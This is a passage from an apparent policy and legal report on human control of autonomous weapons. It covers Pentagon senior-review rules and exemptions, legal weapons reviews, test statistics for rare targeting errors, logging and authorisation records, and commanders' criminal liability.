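The medical comparison is weaker on consent and interpretation. Unlike patients, who accept risks to themselves, a commander accepts risks on behalf of strangers. When a directive does not fit the patient's condition, a doctor can consult the family or use professional judgment, but a munition applies what its crew entered. An advance control directive therefore needs an expiry date and explicit conditions under which it stops applying. Devitt offers only a method and leaves the legal requirements, prohibitions and limits to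 be settled for each weapon.

### The Naval Postgraduate School's mission language

*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman and Blais, 2020) addresses the gap between the order and the settings by using the same text for both. Their group at the US Naval Postgraduate School writes missions in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language, a structured language that an officer can read and a vehicle can carry out. A mission is a list of goals, each specifying an area and what the vehicle does next if the goal succeeds or fails.

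In one sample mission, an underwater vehicle has five goals:

| Goal | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search area A | Go to 2 | Go to 3 |
| 2. Sample the water in area A | Go to 3 | Go to 5 |
| 3. Search area B | Go to 4 | Go to 4 |
| 4. Meet another vessel in area C | Go to 5 | Go to 5 |
| 5. Travel to the recovery point | Mission complete | Mission aborted |

This mission has only three possible routes: 1-2-3-4-5, 1-3-4-5 and 1-2-5. An officer who traces them will notice that if the water sampling fails, the vehicle goes straight to the recovery point without meeting the other vessel. That may be what the officer wants, but it would be easy to miss in a page of ordinary code.

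Brutzman and Blais propose that an officer approving an order should be able to say, "I understand and approve this mission", or that the officer's own team could carry it out. If not, the order probably needs rewriting. Software then checks the order's format and numbers, and a second check uses formal definitions of the terms to look for contradictions. The vehicle records its actions in a related format, so reviewers can replay the mission and compare it with the order.

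The sample missions include finding a sailor overboard and defending a merchant ship from pirates, where a human commander has to authorise lethal force. In another, a defensive system detects false threat signals that appear to come from a hospital ship. A system that fires as soon as it detects a threat would attack the hospital ship. The proposed version first compares the signals with other information about the ship's identity, which exposes the deception. It also lacks the human authorisation it needs to use lethal force, so it reports the threat and searches for whoever is responsible.

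By March 2020, Brutzman and Blais were testing representative missions in simulation and had left real-world missions for future work. Those tests are good evidence that people can write orders in this form and that software can check them, but not that a vehicle at sea will identify ships correctly. If a sensor wrongly classifies a ferry as a warship, a mission without contradictions will still lead to an attack on the ferry. Brutzman and Blais accept machine learning as an aid to identification but not as a way to follow rules of engagement.

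An earlier thesis at the same school, *Rules of Engagement Policies Automation for Ballistic Missile Defense System* (Sanders, 2009), gave people a much smaller part. It proposed turning rules of engagement into software that would do all the checking, with people only able to override it. The two proposals differ partly because a missile in flight leaves little time for anyone to authorise a shot. With a slower weapon, an officer has time to read the mission before launch, so a readable format is useful.

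### A specimen record

The record matters most for a weapon that may attack targets its commander did not know about when it was activated. The *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) describes such a use. The sample record below is for the radar-hunting munition, and all its details are invented.

| Line | Entry | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Radar-hunting munition, software version 4.2; approved for searches of up to six hours over land | Whether the approval covered this version and use |
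| Purpose | Protect aircraft crossing the coast between 02:00 and 03:00 | Whether each attack served the purpose |
| Authorising officer | Commander, 2nd Brigade; name and signature, 23:40; authority from task force order 17 | Whether the officer had authority and signed before activation |
| Operator | Name; certified on version 4.2 | Whether the training matched the weapon |
| Target class | Type R air-defence radars that are transmitting; nothing else | Whether the settings and the objects attacked fitted the description |
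| Area | Box of 10 by 6 kilometres with listed corners; no attack within 1 kilometre of the hospital | Whether each attack was inside the box and outside the exclusion |
| Civilians | No civilians seen near the three known radar sites at 22:30; the rest of the box not checked since noon | What the commander knew, and how old it was |
| Start and end | Search from 01:45 to 03:10 | Whether any attack came too early or too late |
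| Number of attacks | Four munitions, one attack each | Whether the total stayed within the limit |
| Stopping conditions | Raid cancelled, ceasefire, civilians reported near a target, or navigation error above 100 metres | When someone learned of the condition, and how soon the search stopped |
| Lost link | Hold fire after 20 seconds without confirmation; after two minutes, fly out to sea and disarm | Whether the munition behaved as ordered |
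| Logs | Settings, detections, operator commands, link status and faults | Whether anything is missing |

Weaknesses in a plan are most likely to show in the line on civilians. The munition may find a fourth radar in a part of the box that nobody has checked since noon, more than 15 hours before the search ends. The commander should order a new check of the whole box or shrink the box to the area staff have checked. Staff should also attach the calculation used to set the box's size, so that a reviewer can question the assumptions.

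The start and end times need to match the purpose. The ten minutes after 03:00 allow for late aircraft, but an extension to 05:00 would need a new reason and signature.

The stopping conditions depend on the radio link. In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), the United States accepted that an attack on an authorised target can still be "unintended" if circumstances change significantly after the authorisation, for example because of a ceasefire. The brigade can pass on news of a ceasefire only while the munition can receive it, so the munition holds fire 20 seconds after losing the link. At 50 metres per second, it would fly a kilometre in that time and could attack a radar on the way. A commander who finds that unacceptable has to shorten the interval, but brief interference will then make the munition hold fire more often.

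### What to log

To find out what happened, a reviewer needs logs as well as the signed record, which shows only what people authorised. The Department of Defense requires technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit. It also requires data collection after initial operational testing, as its test office directs. The directive does not list what a weapon must record about each attack. The Arms Control Association reported that the Senate committee's June draft would have required records of target-selection data and logic.

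A useful log records the software version and every setting at launch, then each change of setting, who made it and when. It also records what the operator's screen displayed, what the operator did, and how well the sensors and the link were working. The *Gettysburg* case shows why the condition of the equipment matters, because a log that recorded "no friendly reply" but not the faulty equipment would make the crew's information look better than it was.

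The log should include objects the weapon rejected as well as those it attacked. If a munition narrowly rejected five civilian weather radars and attacked a sixth, the attack was probably not a freak event, but a reviewer would need the record of the rejections to see that.

A munition's explosion usually destroys its log, and sending everything by radio may be impractical. Video at two megabits per second for the 85 minutes of the specimen search would come to about 1.3 gigabytes. A 200-byte entry for each of 1,000 detections would total only 200 kilobytes, which a slow link of ten kilobits per second could carry in under three minutes. The munition could send these entries as it goes, with a single image just before each attack. Transmitting may reveal the munition's position, and jamming may block the signal, so the crew should always keep a copy of the launch settings on the ground.

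Devitt suggests that logbooks could condense uneventful periods and highlight changes, as happens with the Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance boat. This would help an operator at the end of a long patrol. Reviewers should still have the full log where one survives, because the software might overlook a fishing boat and class that period as uneventful.

Autonomous weapons could improve on older ones by keeping good logs. A rifle, for example, does not record what its user saw. The United States (2019) argued at the Geneva talks that autonomous weapons could make it easier to investigate and report possible violations. But this benefit depends on someone deciding to store the data and protecting it from alteration, for example by sending a copy to an office outside the unit.

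### Whether paperwork proves control

A commander can complete every line of the specimen without thinking about the attack. Staff can copy last night's order and change the date, and a certificate may prove only that an operator attended a course. The United States conceded much of this in a 2018 paper on human-machine interaction, which said that an operator who only reflexively presses a button to approve a weapon's recommendations exercises "little, if any, judgment".

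The Navy's course for ship captains gives some support to the objection. Its slide on who evaluates *Battle Orders* warns that the training organisation will take "a checklist approach" and that a captain's superiors do not always review the orders. The slide says to expect the most thorough review from the ship's own officers and watch teams. They know the ship best, but they work for the captain whose orders they are reviewing. The slide is old, and practice may have changed.

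The objection is a good reason not to accept a signature as proof of judgment, but not to stop keeping records. Without them, a reviewer could not discover that the commander signed 12 search orders in four minutes. Time stamps, rejected plans and changes made after a legal adviser's questions are harder to produce without real work than a completed form. They are still imperfect evidence, because a commander can approve a good plan quickly and staff can add pointless changes to look careful.

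Reviewers can get better evidence by testing what people know. Before activation, someone outside the planning team could ask the commander to state, without looking at the form, where the boundary runs, how old the information about civilians is and what the munition does if it loses its link. The commander should not sign if they cannot answer these questions.

To test operators who approve a machine's recommendations, trainers can insert wrong ones during exercises and count how many the operators catch. The test must include enough wrong recommendations, since an operator who misses one in seven still has about a 5% chance of catching all 20 in a test ((6/7)^20). Trainers should also mix the wrong recommendations into long runs of correct ones, at the pace of a real operation, because an operator who expects a trick every few minutes will be far more alert than one in the sixth hour of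 a quiet night.

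## Reviewing the arrangement before the weapon is fielded

An American autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding, unless it falls into an exempt category. Like other weapons, it also undergoes a legal review to determine whether forces could use it lawfully, and testing to establish what it can do and where it fails. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, note that all three checks rely on the same evidence, so poor testing also weakens the legal and senior reviews. The current procedure dates from January 2023 and may change under the update to the directive that the White House ordered in June 2026.

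### The two approvals

Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development and again before fielding, and any one of them can stop it. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

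For a major programme, formal development starts when the Pentagon commits to engineering a product it could manufacture. For a smaller one, it starts after the preliminary design review, so a team can build early prototypes before senior officials review them. Fielding means making the weapon available for operational use, however the Pentagon bought it. Sending 20 prototypes to a war zone counts as fielding, but taking them to an exercise does not.

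The Department of Defense lists seven things for the officials to verify each time. The table groups them by subject.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgment | The weapon, its controls, doctrine and training have been shown to allow it |
| Time and area | The design keeps engagements within the intended limits, or stops them or gets an operator's input | No separate item |
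| Risk to anything that is not a target | The design and the concept of employment together account for it | No separate item |
| Failure and interference | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and so is monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can correct unwanted behaviour quickly |
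| Training and controls | No separate item | Crews and commanders use adequate training and written methods, and trained operators can understand the controls |
| AI principles | Plans exist to follow them | Use of the weapon will be consistent with them |
| Law | Preliminary legal review complete | Legal review complete |

The first review mostly concerns designs and plans, and the second mostly concerns results. Both cover the weapon and the people and procedures around it. A munition that cannot distinguish an armoured ambulance from a troop carrier might pass the first review if its concept of employment confines it to places without ambulances. That approval is sound only if the restriction holds. Since risk to non-targets is not a separate item at the second review, officials should return to it then and check whether the tests supported the assumption made at the first.

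The directive has the research under secretary oversee the creation of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but it gives no figures, so much depends on how strict the three reviewers choose to be.

A working group advises the senior reviewers but does not make decisions. Its members come from the policy, acquisition and research offices, the general counsel, the AI and testing offices, and the Joint Staff. All are federal employees or serving members of the military, which excludes contractors. If a military service asks, the group also tells it whether a weapon needs senior review, but a service that wrongly believes its weapon is exempt has little reason to ask.

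### The four exemptions

These weapons do not need senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which their users intend them to work autonomously.
- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend a crewed platform, or an installation with people in it, against attacks that are time-critical or come in overwhelming numbers. They may select only materiel targets.
- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by selecting only materiel targets.
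- Autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, such as some forms of jamming.

"Materiel" means military equipment. A crewed aircraft is equipment too, so the word does not guarantee that an exempt weapon will kill nobody.

The Department of Defense listed only three exemptions in the 2012 edition, and this third one was not among them. It is also looser than the second, because it does not require the attack to be time-critical or overwhelming. On a literal reading, an uncrewed patrol boat could select and fire on an approaching crewed boat without senior review, if the patrol boat was defending itself and a person was supervising. The second exemption makes sense because a crew may die while someone considers each shot. That reason is much weaker when there is time for a person to decide and nobody aboard to protect.

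The local-defence exemption covers autonomous weapons under supervision, so it is broader than Human Rights Watch suggests in describing it as an exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. Exempt weapons still need testing, a legal review and approval through the ordinary acquisition system.

### Three weapons in the flowchart

The directive includes a flowchart with four questions. A weapon goes to senior review if the answer to all four is "no", and to ordinary acquisition otherwise. The table applies the questions to three hypothetical weapons.

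| Question | Supervised ship's gun, used against missiles | Munition that searches an area for any armoured vehicle | Same munition, with supply trucks added as targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an earlier approval cover it, or is it only for semi-autonomous use? | No | No | No |
| Is it a supervised defence of people against time-critical or saturation attack on materiel targets only? | Yes | No | No |
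| Is it a supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles or vessels, on materiel targets only? | Not needed | No | No |
| Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel? | Not needed | No | No |
| Result | Exempt | Senior review, twice | New senior review, twice |

The gun's exemption covers only supervised use against missiles. If the Navy wanted to leave the gun in automatic mode with nobody at the console, that use would not meet the second condition and would need senior review.

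The munition is probably not semi-autonomous, though its maker might argue that it is because the operator has chosen "the armoured vehicles in this valley". According to Just Security, "any armored vehicle" is probably too broad a choice of target to qualify, and the glossary excludes general classes of target, which removes most of the doubt.

Approval to use a weapon against armoured vehicles does not extend to trucks. The directive requires a new review if the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, or the enemy's expected countermeasures, differ so substantially that they fall outside what officials approved. An army truck can look almost exactly like a civilian one, so the earlier evidence about mistakes would be of little use. Adding another model of tank might not require a new review if it closely resembled those already tested. The directive sets no numerical threshold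 for "substantially", and the service that wants the change is the first to judge whether it meets that standard. Officials could reduce disputes by specifying in the original approval which vehicles and kinds of terrain it covers.

A weapon built without an autonomous mode can also need review later. If engineers add software that lets a remotely piloted drone choose targets, the department treats the drone as a new autonomous weapon, even if the airframe has been in service for years.

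### The waiver for urgent military need

Any of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review in a case of "urgent military need". The directive doesn't define urgency, limit how long a waiver lasts or require a review once the emergency is over.

Under the 2012 edition of the directive, the deputy secretary could waive everything except the legal review (Congressional Research Service, 2022). The 2023 edition drops the exception for legal review. But its waiver applies only to the paragraphs on senior approval, and the services' duties to test weapons and review their legality are in other parts of the directive. The better reading is that a waiver leaves both duties in place, and an officer who receives a weapon under a waiver should ask to see the results of the tests and the legal review.

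A garrison under siege might have good reason to want 40 untried munitions this week. A sensible waiver of the review would specify the garrison, the number of munitions and the permitted targets, and expire after perhaps 60 days. Without such terms, an emergency purchase can become a standard weapon that no senior official has reviewed.

### What a legal weapons review examines

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not bound by the article, but it has reviewed weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, according to Wood and Hamilton.

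A reviewer first checks whether a treaty bans the weapon, as one bans lasers designed to blind. The reviewer then considers whether the weapon causes needless suffering, whether users can direct it at a particular military objective and limit its effects, and whether it would do prohibited damage to the environment. For most autonomous weapons, the difficult question is whether users can direct the weapon and limit its effects.

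A weapon's design alone rarely settles whether its use would be lawful. Suppose a munition recognises armoured vehicles by their heat and shape. In a desert battle between two tank forces, nearly everything it recognises may be a lawful target. In a city where journalists and aid workers drive armoured cars, it might attack those cars. Lawyers therefore examine the weapon's normal or expected use, and may clear it for open country but not for towns. They do not try to foresee every misuse. Their approval does not make any particular attack lawful, so the commander still has to judge each one.

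Any conditions in the lawyer's memorandum, such as "lawful in areas without civilian armoured vehicles", should also appear in the munition's manual and in the checklist for its orders, because a brigade's staff are unlikely to see the memorandum.

### Software that changes after the review

A reviewer can examine one shell and expect the next thousand to behave the same way, but a weapon that uses machine learning may behave differently after engineers retrain its software on new examples. Wood and Hamilton observe that even a small change in the training data can significantly alter a model's behaviour, often in ways that are hard to interpret. They also point out that testing one version can take longer than a company needs to produce the next.

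Suppose a company retrains a munition's software every two weeks and a review takes three months. By the time lawyers approve one version, about six newer ones exist. The army can then field either the approved version, which no longer recognises the enemy's camouflage, or a newer one that nobody has reviewed.

The American directive requires a legal review of modified weapons as well as new ones, but it doesn't specify how large a software change has to be to count as a "modification". Gregory Allen warned in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022) that repeating the senior review after every retraining could make an already formidable barrier insurmountable. He proposed that officials approve the retraining and testing method in advance and list the changes that would require another review. Car regulators treat software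 updates in a similar way.

Allowing some updates without a new review is probably the most practical answer, provided the limits are narrow. For example, officials could let engineers retrain the munition on new pictures of the approved vehicles if the new version makes no more mistakes than the old one on a fixed set of test images. The testers should keep those images from the company, since engineers who know the test can tune the software to pass it. New types of target, new terrain or any change to the abort function would go back for review.

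Wood and Hamilton would place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, for the companies to consult at their discretion. An adviser might notice in the first month that a design has no way to exclude protected sites, when this is still easy to fix. Later versions build on earlier ones, so a fault found at the end forces the company to redo much more work. But an adviser who has helped to shape a weapon may be reluctant to find it unlawful, and a company can choose not to consult its advisers. Somebody else should therefore sign the final review.

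### Legal reviews in Britain, Australia and Sweden

Britain, Australia and Sweden are parties to Additional Protocol I, so for them the review is a treaty obligation. The protocol does not specify how to organise the review or require states to publish the results, and only a minority of its parties are known to have a regular procedure.

The British Ministry of Defence described its own review process in *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016). Military lawyers at the ministry's doctrine centre advise at several stages of a purchase, starting early enough to influence the design. They also consider how the law is likely to develop, which is sensible for a weapon that may serve for 30 years. The ministry does not normally publish individual reviews.

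Australia told the Geneva talks in 2018 that lawyers in its defence department review a weapon against its intended use. In a second paper, in 2019, it placed that review within a longer "system of control" for autonomous weapons, which runs from design and testing through training and rules of engagement to evaluation after use. The legal review therefore doesn't have to settle everything, because later controls can narrow how forces use the weapon. The weakness is that the people at each stage may rely on another stage to catch a problem.

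Since 1974, Sweden has reviewed weapons through a standing delegation that includes medical and technical experts as well as lawyers. This mix suits autonomous weapons because a lawyer working alone may not realise that 300 test runs on one range are little evidence of how a weapon will perform on another.

None of these published accounts describes anything quite like the American senior review, a separate process in which three named officials approve autonomous weapons. That review makes it clearer which senior officials are responsible. The British and Australian procedures, like the American legal review, apply to new weapons whether or not they are autonomous, so nobody can avoid them by arguing that a weapon is not autonomous.

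### What tests can establish about rare mistakes

The Department of Defense requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, including a search for unexpected behaviour. Even if a weapon passes every test, considerable doubt remains about rare mistakes.

Suppose testers fly the munition's seeker past 300 civilian vehicles and it accepts none of them as a target. The true rate of mistakes could still be about 1%. If it were exactly 1%, the chance of 300 correct results in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. Statisticians therefore describe 1% as the upper limit at 95% confidence. For any number n of independent trials without a failure:

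Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3 ÷ n

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the true failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A single mistake in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

Whether a 1% error rate is good enough depends on how many civilian vehicles the munition will examine. If it examines 50 during a search and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. To be confident that this chance is below 1% for the whole search, testers would need to show that the error rate per vehicle is below about 0.02%, which takes roughly 15,000 trials without a failure.

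It is just as important that the trials are independent. If the testers photographed 30 vehicles ten times each in the same light, they have something closer to 30 trials than 300, and the limit is nearer 10%. The trials also have to resemble the conditions of the war. If the 300 vehicles were spread equally over six kinds of terrain, including snow, only 50 were tested in snow. The limit for snow would then be almost 6%, and a commander in the Arctic should use that figure.

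Simulation makes thousands of trials affordable, but it can reveal only the mistakes that its model of the world can produce. Testers can use it to search for conditions in which the weapon fails, then recreate a sample of those conditions outdoors. They can also carry the seeker on an ordinary aircraft and record what it would have attacked, without using up a munition each time. Neither method can show what new tactics an enemy will devise later.

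Trials held before a software update tested a different version of the software. The directive requires tests, automated where feasible, to confirm that an update has not degraded critical safety features. It also requires evidence, before fielding, that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unwanted behaviour. Each correction also has to be tested, because it changes the software again.

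### How many weapons have been through the review

The Pentagon has not published how many weapons it has reviewed, approved, refused or granted a waiver. A spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet "been required to undergo" the senior review. Breaking Defense inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or any that did had received a waiver. In 2022, Allen wrote for CSIS that no Pentagon organisation had tried to get a weapon through the review.

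Since then, officials have declined to comment. According to Human Rights Watch, one told campaigners in January 2023 that the department was "constantly having conversations" about which weapons fell under the directive, but would not discuss individual systems. An official gave Vincent (2023) much the same answer that October, without giving a reason. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing any lethal autonomous weapons.

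The public record therefore suggests that no weapon passed the review in the policy's first decade, and it doesn't show whether any has passed since. The defence committees in Congress should know more, because the law now entitles them to an annual report on approvals and to notice of each waiver.

The lack of applicants is weak evidence that the review is rigorous, though Allen regards it as perhaps the strongest proof. Developers may have had no such weapon to offer, or may have designed or described their weapons to qualify for an exemption. Some misunderstood the rules. Allen gives the example of an army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements, who said in 2021 that policy required a person to authorise every engagement. It did not, and the directive exempted the colonel's category of weapon from senior review.

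### Criticism of the review, and the replies

Human Rights Watch wants the reviews to be transparent and the waivers limited, and it objects that the directive does not make clear who decides whether a weapon needs review. This last complaint is probably the most important in practice. Secrecy about a weapon's sensors may be justified, but if a service can quietly classify its own weapon as exempt, the three officials may never learn that there was a weapon to review.

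The department could meet much of the criticism by publishing yearly totals of weapons submitted, approved, refused and waived, and of exemptions claimed under each category. These totals would reveal little about how any weapon works. If the numbers were very small, readers might infer that a secret programme exists, but delaying publication by a year or two would reduce that risk.

Defenders reply that the procedure is demanding and has become clearer. An official quoted by the Department of Defense in 2023 said the directive was fundamentally sound and needed only "some tweaks", including clarifying which weapons need senior review. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense (2023) that the clearer rules seemed meant "to give a green light to commanders and project managers", who would now know which requirements they had to meet. Human Rights Watch also worries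 that more specific rules may speed up development. Although clear criteria make approval easier to plan for, they also help reviewers see when a weapon has failed to meet them.

Human Rights Watch's objection to the phrase "sufficient confidence" is less persuasive. The 2023 edition of the directive requires sufficient confidence that weapons will work properly, where the 2012 edition used the stronger word "ensure". No number of tests can ensure that a weapon never makes a mistake, so "confidence" is more accurate. The real fault is that the directive does not specify how much confidence is sufficient.

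Human Rights Watch also fears that a new definition of "unintended engagement" covers attacks on the wrong target but not unintended harm to civilians nearby. The full definition does, however, include unacceptable collateral damage, meaning harm beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A Pentagon official told campaigners that the change was meant to broaden the term.

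The most basic objection to the directive is that it requires a review of autonomous weapons that target people instead of prohibiting them. The three officials may approve such a weapon, and a waiver can remove even that step. Supporters of the American approach see this flexibility as an advantage, since nobody knows what future weapons will be able to do. Better documentation will not resolve that disagreement. The directive also does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones, because it applies only to the Department of Defense.

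### Cuts to the testing office

The office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets standards for realistic trials, approves test plans for major weapons and judges whether the weapons it oversees have met the standard. It also has a seat on the working group for autonomous weapons.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* reports that he justified the cuts by saying the office performed redundant and nonessential functions and slowed the delivery of weapons. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) puts the reductions at about 74% of staff and almost 80% of the budget. It cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that authorised civilian posts fell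 from 126 to 30.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

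The number of weapons the office oversees has fallen too. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the watchdog group POGO, reports that 99 programmes were dropped from the office's oversight list. Military Times (2026) reports that in February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route to the field. New autonomous weapons could easily take that route.

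The directive still requires rigorous tests whether or not the office oversees a weapon, but the service that wants the weapon may now be the only one checking the results. The three officials who approve a weapon have less independent evidence with which to challenge an optimistic account, although a service can run excellent trials by itself and none of these findings concerns a particular autonomous weapon. Outsiders also have less evidence, because the Pentagon has stopped issuing public reports on weapons testing, as *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported in August. The Pentagon says the cuts save money.

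Reviewers are also under pressure to work faster. In a September memorandum on counter-drone weapons, Hegseth told them to treat delay as an operational risk (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). The memorandum also made a joint task force the central store for hazard assessments and approved safety measures. One service could then reuse another's work, which could save time without lowering standards.

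Under the corrected version of Hegseth's counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. In *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, Vincent (2026) adds that completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser.

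Many counter-drone weapons are probably exempt from senior review because they defend people or equipment against fast attacks while an operator supervises. The legal and safety reviews would then be the main checks before fielding. Delay can lead to deaths if drones are attacking a base. But refusing a dangerous weapon now triggers a report of risk, and the published accounts of the memorandum mention no similar report for approving one too soon. The task force could correct this by also recording each mistaken engagement and near miss, which office cleared the weapon, and which tests that office relied on.

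## Examining what happened after use and who answers for it

Officials approve a weapon based on tests and expectations of how it will perform. After an attack, investigators can compare those expectations with what the weapon did and consider whether anyone should answer for the difference. A commander can be criminally responsible for an attack they personally ordered, or for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, but neither rule was written for a machine that selects a target nobody intended.

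### How armed forces review an attack

Staff assess a strike mainly to decide whether to attack again, and this assessment can miss a mistake. If a radar-hunting munition destroys an airport's weather radar, the imagery will show a destroyed radar, and a hurried analyst may record a success. The analyst also has to check that the commander had authorised attacks on that kind of object, and look for civilian casualties. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Larry Lewis, the analyst behind the study of mistaken attacks in Afghanistan, who thinks it matters less whether a person or a machine decides than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards".

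Monitoring means examining many uses together. If a munition's seeker rejected 20% of the objects it examined in tests but rejects 45% during its first month in the field, the surroundings probably differ from those in the tests. Engineers should find out how, even if no attack has gone wrong. One office needs the records from every unit, because five brigades that each see one odd attack may each dismiss it, while an analyst with all five reports would look for a common cause.

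Incident reports supply much of this information, and the repository of failures and near misses in the Senate committee's June draft would have collected them. These reports also have legal consequences, because a commander who has received a warning can no longer say the next failure was a surprise. Units therefore have a reason not to write them. The US Air Force handles a similar problem with aircraft accidents by running a confidential safety investigation separately from the legal one, and the same separation would suit autonomous weapons.

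A Pentagon directive requires commanders to investigate alleged violations of the law when there is credible evidence, according to Miller's *Command Responsibility*, a 2021 law-review article. Miller, a US Army lawyer, expects this duty to fall to a high level of command for autonomous weapons, because investigators will have the necessary experts only at that level. But the same high command may have approved the weapon or pressed for its use.

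An administrative investigation establishes what happened and can lead to a reprimand, dismissal from a post or new procedures. A criminal investigation gathers evidence for a court martial, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Many serious mistakes never go beyond an administrative investigation. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. US Central Command found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but had not known they were attacking a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative penalties, and nobody faced a court martial.

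### What an investigator has to reconstruct

| Question | Main evidence | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the attack? | Signed orders, delegations of authority, times of approval | Treating approval of a search as approval of this target |
| Within which limits? | Terms of the weapon's approval, rules of engagement, settings at launch | Assuming that the settings matched the order |
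| What did the system report? | Sensor data, alerts, a recording of the operator's screen | Assuming that people saw everything the system stored |
| What did people know, or have reason to find out? | Dated intelligence files, test results, earlier incident reports, training records | Judging them by what came out later |
| Who could have stopped it, and until when? | Radio-link records, abort commands, the list of people with authority to halt | Naming someone who had the authority but not the information |
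| What did the weapon hit? | Wreckage, imagery, witnesses, hospital and school records | Relying only on the attacker's own imagery |

Investigators should secure an exact copy of the software before anyone updates it. They can then replay the recorded sensor data through that version to see whether it makes the same choice. By changing one thing at a time, such as the angle of the sun or the vehicle parked beside the target, they may find the conditions that produce the error. This can work even when nobody can explain why the software made its choice, but only if the sensor data survived the explosion.

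Investigators should ask separately whether each person could have stopped the attack. An operator may have had a working abort button for 40 seconds but no reason to press it, while an intelligence analyst 1,000 miles away knew the building was a clinic but had no way to reach the operator. Neither could have prevented the attack alone, so the investigators should then look for whoever was responsible for connecting them.

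### Responsibility for an attack personally ordered

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) sets out how a commander can be directly liable for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon. The paper is about software that attacks computer networks, but the same law applies to munitions. A commander is a perpetrator if they launch the weapon intending to kill civilians or knowing that it will kill them in the ordinary course of events. A commander who knowingly helps someone else commit the crime is an accomplice.

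The International Criminal Court requires a commander's knowledge of the consequences to amount to virtual certainty, and Buchan and Tsagourias note that recklessness is not enough. Suppose tests show that a munition mistakes one bus in 20 for a troop carrier, and a commander sends it along a road where one bus is running. The commander has taken a 5% risk of killing the passengers, which may be disgraceful but falls far short of knowing that they will die.

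If the munition examines 100 buses on a road, with an independent 5% chance of mistaking each one for a target, the chance that it mistakes at least one is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%. The commander then knows almost for certain that the munition will target a bus, though not which one. It is unclear whether a court would accept this kind of statistical knowledge. If it did, a commander could be guilty for one large operation but innocent for 100 small ones with the same expected number of deaths.

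Buchan and Tsagourias think commanders can be held directly liable when an autonomous weapon is used against stable targets in well-understood surroundings. They think direct liability fails when the weapon makes its own targeting decisions in a complex, changing environment, because the commander neither intended the crime nor knew it would happen.

### Command responsibility

Command responsibility holds commanders responsible for crimes they did not order but should have stopped or punished. War crimes tribunals developed the doctrine after the Second World War. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, contains the best-known modern version. The United States is not a party to the statute, and its commanders would normally answer under American military law, which has offences such as dereliction of duty.

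Buchan and Tsagourias identify three elements in Article 28:

- There was a relationship of superior and subordinate.
- The superior knew, or should have known, that subordinates were about to commit crimes or had committed them.
- The superior failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them for investigation and prosecution.

The command relationship depends on effective control, which means a real ability to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes. Formal rank only creates a presumption of effective control, and someone without rank can have it. The measures a court expects also depend on what was within the commander's power, so distance and poor communications count in the commander's favour.

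Courts have used two tests for what the commander should have known. The tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda asked whether the commander "had reason to know", meaning that available information would have put them on notice. The Rome Statute's test, "should have known", goes further and imposes a duty to find out. If a brigade's munitions had twice attacked tractors but the unit that saw this did not report it, the brigade commander might escape liability under the tribunals' test. Under the Rome Statute, prosecutors could ask why a commander using a new weapon had no system for learning what it hit.

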